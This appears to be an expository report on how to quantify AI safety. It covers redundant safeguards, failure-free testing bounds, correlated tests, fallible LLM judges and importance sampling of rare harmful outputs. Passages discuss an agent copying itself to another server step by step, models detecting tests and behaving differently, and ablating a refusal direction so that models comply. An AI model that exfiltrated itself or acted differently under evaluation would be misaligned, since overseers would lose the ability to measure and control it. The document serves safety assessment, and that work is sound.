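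An assessor has to estimate both values, and the doubts about them may be connected. If the designers misread the safety requirements, for instance, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability, C, that a common cause defeats both systems. The bound becomes

C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They chose 10⁻⁵ for C because British nuclear guidance recommends it as the lowest claim for common causes. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on the method, uses 10⁻³ for P_B and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A backup that is ten times more likely to be faultless doesn't even halve the bound, because C sets a floor.

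Littlewood and Rushby quote another rule for assessors who have only confidence bounds: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the joint rate is below 10⁻⁸.

These bounds apply to one random demand. Littlewood and Rushby leave aside the chance of surviving many demands, which a universal safety claim must address. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would allow 20,000 unsafe events in a billion interactions. But their reasoning gives a much better answer when applied directly to the whole deployment. If the second safeguard is faultless and no common cause defeats both, there will be no unsafe events, however often the model fails. So the chance of any unsafe event is at most the probability that the second safeguard has a fault, plus the probability that a common cause defeats both at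 some point. If these are 1% and 2%, the total risk is at most 3%, even for a model that fails once in a thousand interactions.

For the second of these probabilities, the developer needs the probability that a shared flaw exists, and can't reuse the 10⁻⁵ from the nuclear example. A shared flaw that matters in only one interaction in a million hardly affects the risk of a single interaction, but it is practically certain to matter at least once in a billion. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* likewise gives freedom from failure over a system's lifetime as one reason to estimate the probability that the system has no faults.

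A filter that has to judge the meaning of text is unlikely to be a faultless safeguard. An operating system that never gives an agent permission to delete files, or a backup that the agent can't reach, is more likely to be one. But even simple safeguards can have faults, such as the internet connection left open in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

Safeguards can also interfere when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby point out that if either system can shut down the reactor, either can do so needlessly. A filter that wrongly blocks one reply in a thousand would block about a million of the billion.

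### Bounds that need no independence

If a developer knows nothing about how the safeguards' failures are related, the joint failure rate could be as high as the lowest individual rate. One safeguard would then have to meet the limit of about one in 20 billion on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Bishop and Povyakalo reached a similar conclusion about testing. When a system fails only if every component fails, and their failures could be related in any way, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

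Bounds that don't assume the layers fail independently are much more useful when every layer has to work. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot with three layers of checks. The first checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, the second checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the third keeps its movements safe. For illustration, they suppose that the layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

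The three layers' failure probabilities, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, add up to 0.23, so the robot is safe with probability at least 0.77, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the probability is only slightly higher, at 0.787. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two may work more often on the remaining plans. With illustrative conditional probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 for those two layers, the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857.

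Now suppose that harm required all three layers to fail. With the same numbers, the chance of harm would be 0.04% if the layers failed independently and could be as high as 5% if they didn't. Independence made little difference when one failure was enough, but here it can change the answer by a factor of 125.

Another of the paper's lower limits on safety is incorrect. The paper gets 0.83 by adding to the 0.77 the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which is 0.02 for each of three pairs. But its exact calculation with the same pairs gives 0.826, which is below that limit. The sum is too high because it counts a simultaneous failure of all three layers as safe. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid limit of 0.81.

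### Harms that take several steps

Some harms require an agent to succeed at several steps in sequence. To copy itself to another server, for example, an agent might have to obtain a password, rent a machine, transfer its files and start the copy. Here the unsafe event is completing all k steps. Let N be the total number of attempts at individual steps, and let q now be the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

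If a failed attempt erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run could start at about N places, each with probability q^k, so the risk is about Nq^k. This has the same form as the formula for k independent safeguards, so the permitted q is again about (δ/N)^(1/k).

If the agent keeps its progress, any k successes among the N attempts complete the task. There are about N^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The risk is therefore about (Nq)^k/k! if Nq is small. When Nq is larger, the formula overstates the risk, so it is still safe to use. The table uses exact probabilities for a billion attempts and a 5% budget.

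| Steps | Permitted q if failure erases progress | Permitted q if the agent keeps progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

When the agent keeps its progress, the risk depends only on the product of N and q, so the permitted q falls as 1/N, as it does for a harm with one step. Requiring four steps instead of one raises the permitted q by a factor of only 27, compared with more than 50 million if failures erase progress.

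When a failure erases only part of the progress, the limit falls in between. With a single checkpoint halfway through a four-step task, a failure never erases more than two steps, and the limit is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who assumed that failures erase all progress would set the limit about 140 times too high.

All of this treats the billion attempts as one long campaign, which would make sense if attackers pooled everything they gained. If the attempts instead form ten million separate campaigns of 100, and progress lasts only within a campaign, the permitted q for four steps is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 140,000 times higher than if progress were never lost. Wiping an agent's workspace and replacing its passwords after every hundred attempts could therefore improve safety more than a large improvement in the model would. The reset only works if it removes all the progress, including anything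 the agent has saved elsewhere.

### What forty failed attempts can certify

Evaluators often test a long dangerous task one step at a time, because complete successes are too rare to observe. They set up the situation at the start of each step and let the agent try from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the October 2026 paper by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, calculates what such tests can establish when the agent fails every time.

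They took published results for a task with four steps, or milestones, on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. They then asked how many attempts in deployment this record could cover if the chance of completing the task must be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if it keeps its progress. (A computer-assisted proof raises the 169 to 185.)

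We can reproduce the first number fairly easily:

- Forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time if each attempt had an 8.8% chance of success. At 97.5% confidence, the tests can't rule out a rate that high.
- At that rate, four successes in a row have a probability of about 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.
- A run of four can start at any of the first 166 of 169 attempts, and 166 times 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ is just under 1%.

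If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. At the same 8.8% rate, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and just over 1% in eleven.

The gap widens as the model is used more. For a million attempts at a four-step task and a risk limit of one in 10,000, the paper's best certificates require about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't. So an evaluator has to find out what progress survives a failure before deciding how many tests to run.

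These certificates depend on a condition that the tests don't check. After *every* possible history, including everything the agent remembers and any help from users, the agent's next attempt must be no more likely to succeed than an attempt at the same step in the tests. Limiting the average success rate would not be enough, because a hidden factor could make every step easy at once, as in the paper's two-step example above. An agent that learns from its failures would break the condition, and so might one that reaches a step with useful information that the evaluators' prepared situation lacked. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and others, who found that tests of separate milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The certificates also assume that the agent can't skip a step or reach the goal by another route.

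## Work out how much failure-free testing the rate demands

Once a permitted failure rate is set, someone must show that the model meets it. The most direct way to try is failure-free testing, a run of n tests in which no unsafe event appears. A model that seldom fails can pass by luck, but this becomes less likely as n grows, so a failure-free run puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

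If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n. Suppose we rule out every failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, or α in general. The highest rate that remains is the one at which (1 − p)^n equals α, so

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

This bound is false only if a model with a higher failure rate passes all n tests, which happens with probability less than α. For large n, the bound is very close to −ln α/n. At 95% confidence, −ln α is 2.996, which gives the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

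The rule is best known in medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 30 operations can claim only that the death rate is below about 10%.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the bound to lidar object detection, notes that the number of failure-free tests it gives is also a minimum. Without further assumptions about the failures, fewer independent results can't support the same conclusion, and any failure raises the number required.

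### Fifty-eight clean tests for every interaction

The permitted failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)^N equals 1 − δ. To show that the model meets it, the developer needs enough clean tests to make (1 − p)^n equal α at the same p. If we take logarithms of both equations and divide one by the other, p disappears:

n/N = ln α / ln(1 − δ)

With a 5% risk budget and 95% confidence, the ratio of failure-free tests to deployed interactions must be 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4. The running example of a billion interactions therefore needs 58.4 billion failure-free tests. The ratio is the same for every deployment size, so a pilot with a thousand interactions needs 58,400.

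If each test takes as much computing as a real interaction, the testing takes 58 times as much computing as the deployment it is meant to justify. The largest developers could generate the 58.4 billion replies required, since consumer ChatGPT traffic at its June 2025 level would reach that many messages in about 22 days. But a person who spent 30 seconds reading each reply would need about 55,000 years to read them all.

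### Nineteen with an ignorance prior

A developer could instead calculate the predictive probability that the next N interactions will all be safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) do this with an "ignorance prior", which represents an assessor with no earlier information about the failure rate. In its simplest form, the prior makes all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The chance of m clean results in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^m over all those rates, which is 1/(m + 1). To find the chance that N safe interactions will follow n clean tests, we divide the chance of n + N clean results by the chance of n. This gives (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), or very nearly

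n/(n + N)

For the chance of a safe deployment to be at least 95%, n has to be at least 19N, or 19 billion clean tests in the running example. A test run as long as the deployment gives only a 50% chance.

| Risk budget | Tests needed, 95% confidence | Tests needed, 99% confidence | Tests needed, ignorance prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3N | 6.6N | N |
| 10% | 28N | 44N | 9N |
| 5% | 58N | 90N | 19N |
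| 1% | 298N | 458N | 99N |

The 58N requirement is larger than the 19N one because it keeps the risk within 5% even at the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out. The 19N requirement keeps the *average* risk within 5%, and most of the rates in that average are lower. The difference between Bayesian and classical statistics doesn't explain the gap, since an assessor with the ignorance prior also needs about 58N clean tests to be 95% sure that the *rate* is within its limit. After 19N clean tests, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence would mean a 14.6% risk. After 58N, the average risk is 1.7%.

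Both numbers are well above N because passing N tests without a failure is weak evidence against a failure rate that would be unacceptable in deployment. A model that fails on average once in N interactions has a 37% chance of passing N tests and a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next N interactions. With the ignorance prior, deployment can make up at most a twentieth of the combined total of tests and deployment interactions.

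The ignorance prior is also harsh, since it gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time. Good prior evidence can reduce the 19, and some estimators need far fewer samples than plain testing.

### When a test fails

If one test fails and the developer doesn't change the model, the number of tests required at 95% confidence rises from 58N to 92N, and the number required with the ignorance prior roughly doubles, to 38N. The developer has to choose the length of the run in advance. A developer who plans 58N tests and extends the run to 92N after a single failure gives a model just over the limit a 7.6% chance of passing, because the model can pass at either 58N or 92N.

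Developers usually repair the model instead, which means the earlier tests were run on a different model. Retraining a language model can change its reply to any prompt, including those it used to handle safely, so the cautious course is to restart the count of failure-free tests from zero. If the developer can prove that the repair made nothing worse, the old tests still count, including the failure.

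Even restarting the test from zero after each failure is too lenient if the developer can do it any number of times. Suppose the repairs don't work and the failure rate stays at its limit. Each new run still has a 5% chance of being failure-free, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten runs will be. A developer who expects to need up to ten runs could divide the 5% equally among them, which raises the requirement for each run to about 103N.

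Engineers have tried to keep using the earlier record by fitting a trend to it. In a reliability growth model, each repair lowers the failure rate, and the trend predicts the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied this to an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. They wanted a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued to that level, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So growth models still require very long testing, even if a trend fitted to frequent failures holds for extremely rare ones.

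### Why testing falls short

Butler and Finelli make the same argument about testing a finished system. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means one failure in about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

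That part of the argument is out of date, because an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure is about 16 days. In the terms used here, such a system has a very small N. Faster testing helps a developer only if testing speed grows faster than use of the model.

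Splitting the system into separate parts and multiplying their failure rates doesn't help either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with a vote deciding the output. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers could easily take that result as proof of independence and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

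Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion after looking at testing, growth models, redundant designs and good engineering practice. Each kind of argument had limits, and even together they fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In 2011 they wrote that this message remained valid, but they rejected the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ often attributed to them. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

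They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifts to whether we can trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each result is correct. For language models, establishing that trust may well be harder than running enough tests.

Littlewood and Strigini disagree with people who use the infeasibility argument to defend certifying systems without any numerical demonstration. They think a calculation is useful when it shows that we have little reason to be confident in a system before its deployment.

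### What 520 clean prompts establish

Kaur's July 2026 audit compares eight widely used safety test suites with the number of prompts such claims require. The suites contain 250 to 2,100 prompts. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the harm rate. A clean result on 2,100 prompts lowers that bound to 0.14%.

Kaur also calculates the chance of "false certification", in which a model with a given harm rate passes every test. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model has a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

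So these suites are useful for common harms, and Kaur argues against dismissing them. Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate.

Even large failure-free tests support a universal safety claim for relatively few interactions. At 95% confidence, 520 prompts without a failure support a 5% risk budget for fewer than nine interactions, and 2,100 support it for about 36. Kaur's example of a ceiling on feasible testing, 100,000 prompts, would cover about 1,700 interactions. That ceiling looks low for automated tests, since Williams and colleagues replayed 1.3 million conversations, but even that many without a failure would cover only about 22,000 interactions.

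The audit is also limited because Kaur assumes the harm rates and the suites measure different things. One suite, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

Testers can learn much more from each trial if an unsafe model would probably fail it and an acceptable one would probably pass. Suppose a campaign by skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1). Kaur calculates that testers using ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds that far from a harm rate of 0.001 towards half that rate. But if each campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would shift the odds by less than a factor of 8.

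These percentages are illustrative. To measure the first, developers need a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost none report such a check. An entire campaign counts as one trial, because each prompt in it depends on the replies to earlier ones.

A good campaign can therefore give strong evidence that a model has no serious weakness that attackers would find. It can't distinguish a model that fails once in ten billion interactions from one that meets the required rate of one in 19.5 billion, because it would almost certainly find no failures in either.

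### A million outputs from a thousand prompts

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 prompts, samples 1,000 replies to each, and finds nothing unsafe among the million outputs. If the outputs were independent, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to three in a million. But replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how alike they are: at 0, sharing a prompt makes no difference, and at 1, all replies to a prompt are safe or all are unsafe. With m replies per prompt, the usual formula for the effective sample size is

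n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 500.5, and the million outputs count as about 2,000 independent tests. The limit on the failure rate rises 500-fold, to 0.15%.

To see why, suppose that dangerous prompts produce an unsafe reply half the time and all other prompts are harmless. A thousand replies to each prompt will expose any dangerous ones in the set, but ten would nearly always have been enough. The developer has in effect checked 1,000 prompts to see whether any are dangerous. Because dangerous prompts are twice as common as unsafe replies, this is as good as checking 2,000 independent replies, and generating more replies to the same prompts can't raise that number.

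Kaur warns that this formula is an approximation and recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate. With the same ρ, the million failure-free tests are equivalent to about 7,500 independent tests under that model, because it assumes that many prompts fail only rarely, and repeating prompts helps to find those. Both figures are less than 1% of the million tests run.

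Results within real tests can be strongly correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, measured a ρ of 0.258 among 20 outputs per prompt, so its 2,400 outputs provided as much information as about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation was about 0.9, so roughly 40 questions provided as much information as one independent question.

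Published safety results seldom allow readers to make this correction. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

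Repeated sampling does help classify individual prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses only 92.5% of the time. But the majority verdict is the wrong standard for a claim that every interaction is safe, because a prompt that fails three times in 20 would count as safe.

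### When more clean tests are bad news

A test's result can also depend on the results before it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with the failure rate, p, and the probability, λ (lambda), that the test right after a failure also fails. When p is small, the chance of a long run of n tests without a failure is about e^(−(1 − λ)pn), so each failure-free test provides about 1 − λ times as much evidence as an independent one. If λ is 0.99, the running example needs 5.8 trillion tests instead of 58.4 billion.

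If λ is 1, either all the tests pass or all fail. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands would then have a probability of nearly 0.9999 of passing every test, however many were run. Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen if the tests are unrepresentatively easy or the oracle doesn't detect failures.

They then calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify after a clean run, given some doubt about independence. This confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A simpler example shows why. Suppose an assessor with the ignorance prior thinks there is a 1% chance that the judge that checks the replies is blind to the unsafe event. A blind judge always reports a clean run, while under this prior a working judge would report 100 clean results only about 1% of the time. So after about 100 clean tests,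 the assessor should think the judge is as likely to be blind as working. After 10,000, the probability that it is blind is 99%.

An assessor who had started with an even chance that the model never fails would end with only about a 2% doubt about the judge. Confidence therefore collapses only if the assessor thought beforehand that such a good model was very unlikely. Salako and Zhao also find, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. An isolated failure shows that the judge can detect failures and that they don't all occur together. Testers can get similar reassurance about the judge by adding known unsafe replies to the run and checking whether the judge catches them.

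Dependence in deployment can instead loosen the requirement. When a cache serves each stored reply to 1,000 users, the permitted failure rate is 1,000 times higher, so 58.4 million clean tests are enough if each uses a different stored reply. If the developer tested every stored reply 1,000 times, each set of 1,000 would count as one test, and the developer would again need 58.4 billion in total. Assuming independence therefore makes the permitted rate for such a deployment stricter than necessary, but it risks overcounting the tests.

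### Tests unlike real use

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for queries like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This shows that the suites differ from ordinary use, but not whether they differ from real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

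A developer can adjust the bound for a known mismatch between test queries and deployment queries. If no kind of query is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in the test, so the bound becomes 30/n. If the test leaves out one kind of query entirely, the test gives no bound on the deployment failure rate. Leaving out even one rewording of a question can hide a serious risk, as with the question that Angell and colleagues put to Phi-4.

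A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can often detect tests, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour.

### Judges that miss harm

With billions of replies to check, developers have to use automated judges, often other language models. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how a judge's mistakes change what a test establishes. If the judge flags a share T of unsafe replies and a share F of safe ones, a model with failure rate p has replies flagged at the rate

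F + (T − F)p

If the judge never flags a safe reply, F is zero and the flagged rate is Tp. A run without flags then gives an upper bound of 3/(nT) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a judge based on GPT-4o-mini passed 13 of 112 responses labeled unsafe by humans. That puts T at 88% and raises the requirement modestly, from 58N to 66N. A cruder judge can be much worse. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a program that looked for set phrases missed most of the unsafe responses.

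Other judges wrongly flag safe responses. The one in *SARSteer* (2025) missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. At that rate, it would raise about eight billion false alarms in 58.4 billion tests, so the run could never appear failure-free, even if every response were safe.

Feng and colleagues estimate T and F from a small set of human-labeled replies and correct for both, including the uncertainty in the estimates. This works when failures are fairly common, as in one of their simulations with a threshold of 25%, but not when the limit is one in 19.5 billion. Even if F were one in a million, the running example would produce about 58,400 false alarms, and a model at the permitted limit would add about three real failures. The number of false alarms would vary randomly by around 240, which would hide the real failures. People would have to read every flagged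 reply, which would take about 490 hours at 30 seconds each.

Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal the harm the judge missed. An average T can hide a type of harm that the judge almost never catches. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that language-model judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe financial advice, and that different judges often disagreed about the same output. A developer therefore needs to measure T separately for the unsafe event in the claim, using examples as subtle as the ones the model might produce.

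Asking the same judge to rate an answer again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models each judge the same answers ten times by checking them against a reference. On the main set of questions, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and Zhang and Martinez estimated that no number of repeats would have been equivalent to more than two.

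## Estimate failure rates too low for plain sampling

Most of the replies collected by plain sampling are safe. If a model answers a prompt unsafely once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 500 replies has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then adjusts the estimate to correct for this, so a few hundred samples can be enough to estimate such a rate. Other methods replace some of the sampling with calculation or proof. Most of them deal with one prompt at a time, which is much easier than measuring a model's average failure rate over a year of use.

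### Sample from a worse model and reweight

Suppose a prompt asks for dangerous instructions. The original model gives them directly once in 100,000 attempts and as part of a story nine times in 100,000, so its elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴. To estimate this by importance sampling, a tester would:

1. alter the model so that it complies much more often;
2. sample replies from the altered model and judge each one;
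3. give each unsafe reply a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one;
4. add up these weights and divide by the total number of replies, including the safe ones.

The table shows the expected result for 100 replies. It treats each kind of answer as a single reply, though real replies differ in wording and each has its own weight.

| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 100 | Contribution |
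|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Instructions in a story | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.009 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 60 | 0 (safe) |

The contributions add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 10⁻⁴, the correct answer. In a real run the counts would vary, and the estimate would typically be off by about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 560,000 replies to be as accurate.

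In symbols, the estimate from n replies is

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and altered models. Averaged over many runs, this equals the true probability, provided the altered model can produce every unsafe reply that the original can.

A tester can calculate p and q because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. Outside testers often can't see the token probabilities. The weight is also a product, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 0.1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 10,000-token agent run changes by a factor of about 22,000. Estimates are therefore likely to be much noisier for long agent runs than for short replies.

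Importance sampling is much older than language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits Wu and Hilton's 2024 paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, with formalising the problem of rare-event estimation for these models. Wu and Hilton varied the input and estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular token. Later work has mostly kept the prompt fixed and varied the reply.

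### Ten thousand attempts at the same question

Angell and colleagues first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one reply per request. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around safety training). Each model answered each request once at the least random setting, and then 10,000 times with ordinary randomness. An automated judge scored the replies.

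| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful reply, even if the model never produced one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, but a false alarm rate of one in 50,000 would account for the whole figure if false alarms were equally likely on every request.

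To make the altered models, the researchers compared a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and they partly removed this direction. They could also mix some of the original model back in, or switch back to it after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

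Estimates from 1,000 replies by the altered model agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies on most requests. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. It also worked on harmless leading questions that might prompt a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped most where such replies were rarest.

The comparison can't confirm failure-rate estimates much below 10⁻⁴, because at lower rates 10,000 ordinary replies would probably contain no failures. It left out requests with no failures in their 10,000 replies, although a better method would be most useful for those requests.

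Importance sampling is also very sensitive to false alarms. In the worked example, a refusal has a weight of 1.7, thousands of times the weight of an unsafe reply. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 100 replies, the estimate would rise from 0.01% to about 1.7%.

The estimates did identify dangerous rewordings of the requests. The researchers sampled 100 ordinary replies to each of 100 requests, and 100 more to each request's rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

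Their forecasts for unseen rewordings rest on a simple formula. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They took F directly from the test queries, so F is 1 above the highest probability in the test, and the forecast there is zero however large n becomes. This did little harm in their small experiment, but it would be a serious flaw for a billion queries. Jones and colleagues avoid it by using a fitted line.

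### When the altered model fails in the wrong way

Suppose the tester in the worked example had altered the model differently, so that it gave direct instructions in 40% of replies but told the story in only one in a million. The original model's failures would still be mostly stories.

Direct instructions now have a weight of 0.000025. In 1,000 replies, the tester would see about 400 direct instructions and no stories, and would estimate a rate of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too low. About one run in a thousand would include a story, whose weight of 90 would raise the estimate to 9%, or 900 times too high. The estimates still average out to the true value over many runs, but almost every run gives an estimate that is too low. Measured by variance, the usual measure of accuracy, sampling from this altered model is 81 times less efficient than plain sampling.

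Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. Testers often check the weights for stability, since a few huge weights are a sign of trouble, but the bad runs above pass this check perfectly because all 400 weights are identical. Yang and colleagues therefore use the check to guide the training of their altered model, and warn that it can't certify that the model covers failures nobody has seen.

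Angell and colleagues mix in the original model's probabilities at each token. This ensures that no reply becomes impossible, but a reply can still become extremely unlikely. With an equal mixture, a 20-token reply is guaranteed only about a millionth of its original probability.

A stronger precaution is to draw a fixed share of whole replies from the original model. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But if the tester sees no failures of some kind in n replies, the rule of three puts the mixture's rate of that failure at no more than 3/n, so the original model's rate could be as high as 30/n, compared with 3/n under plain sampling.

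No altered model avoids this problem completely. Probabilities add up to one, so a model that makes some replies more likely must make others less likely, which makes any failures among them harder to find. Importance sampling can therefore give a much better estimate when the tester has good reason to think the altered model fails in the same ways as the original, but without such a reason it can't give a better guaranteed upper limit than plain sampling.

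Very low estimates are especially suspect, because they can result from under-coverage as well as from a low failure rate. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the question about gender was zero, but the true rate must be above zero, because a model sampled with ordinary randomness gives every reply some probability. The estimate for one rewording of that question was 14%.

### Down to one in a billion

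Altering a model by steering its activations requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model's weights using a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the behaviour. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command, with or without permission. A signal that is too narrow can lead the altered model away from some of the real failures, which is worse than wasting samples on harmless attempts, as a signal that is too broad does. A penalty during training makes the altered model less likely to concentrate on a few easy routes to the behaviour.

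The tests covered more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma. Most of the events were the appearance of one particular token in a short text. Researchers can check estimates for such simple events because, at each step of an ordinary run, the model produces the probability that the token comes next, whether or not it does. Adding up those probabilities until the token appears, and averaging over runs, gives an accurate reference value without waiting for the event.

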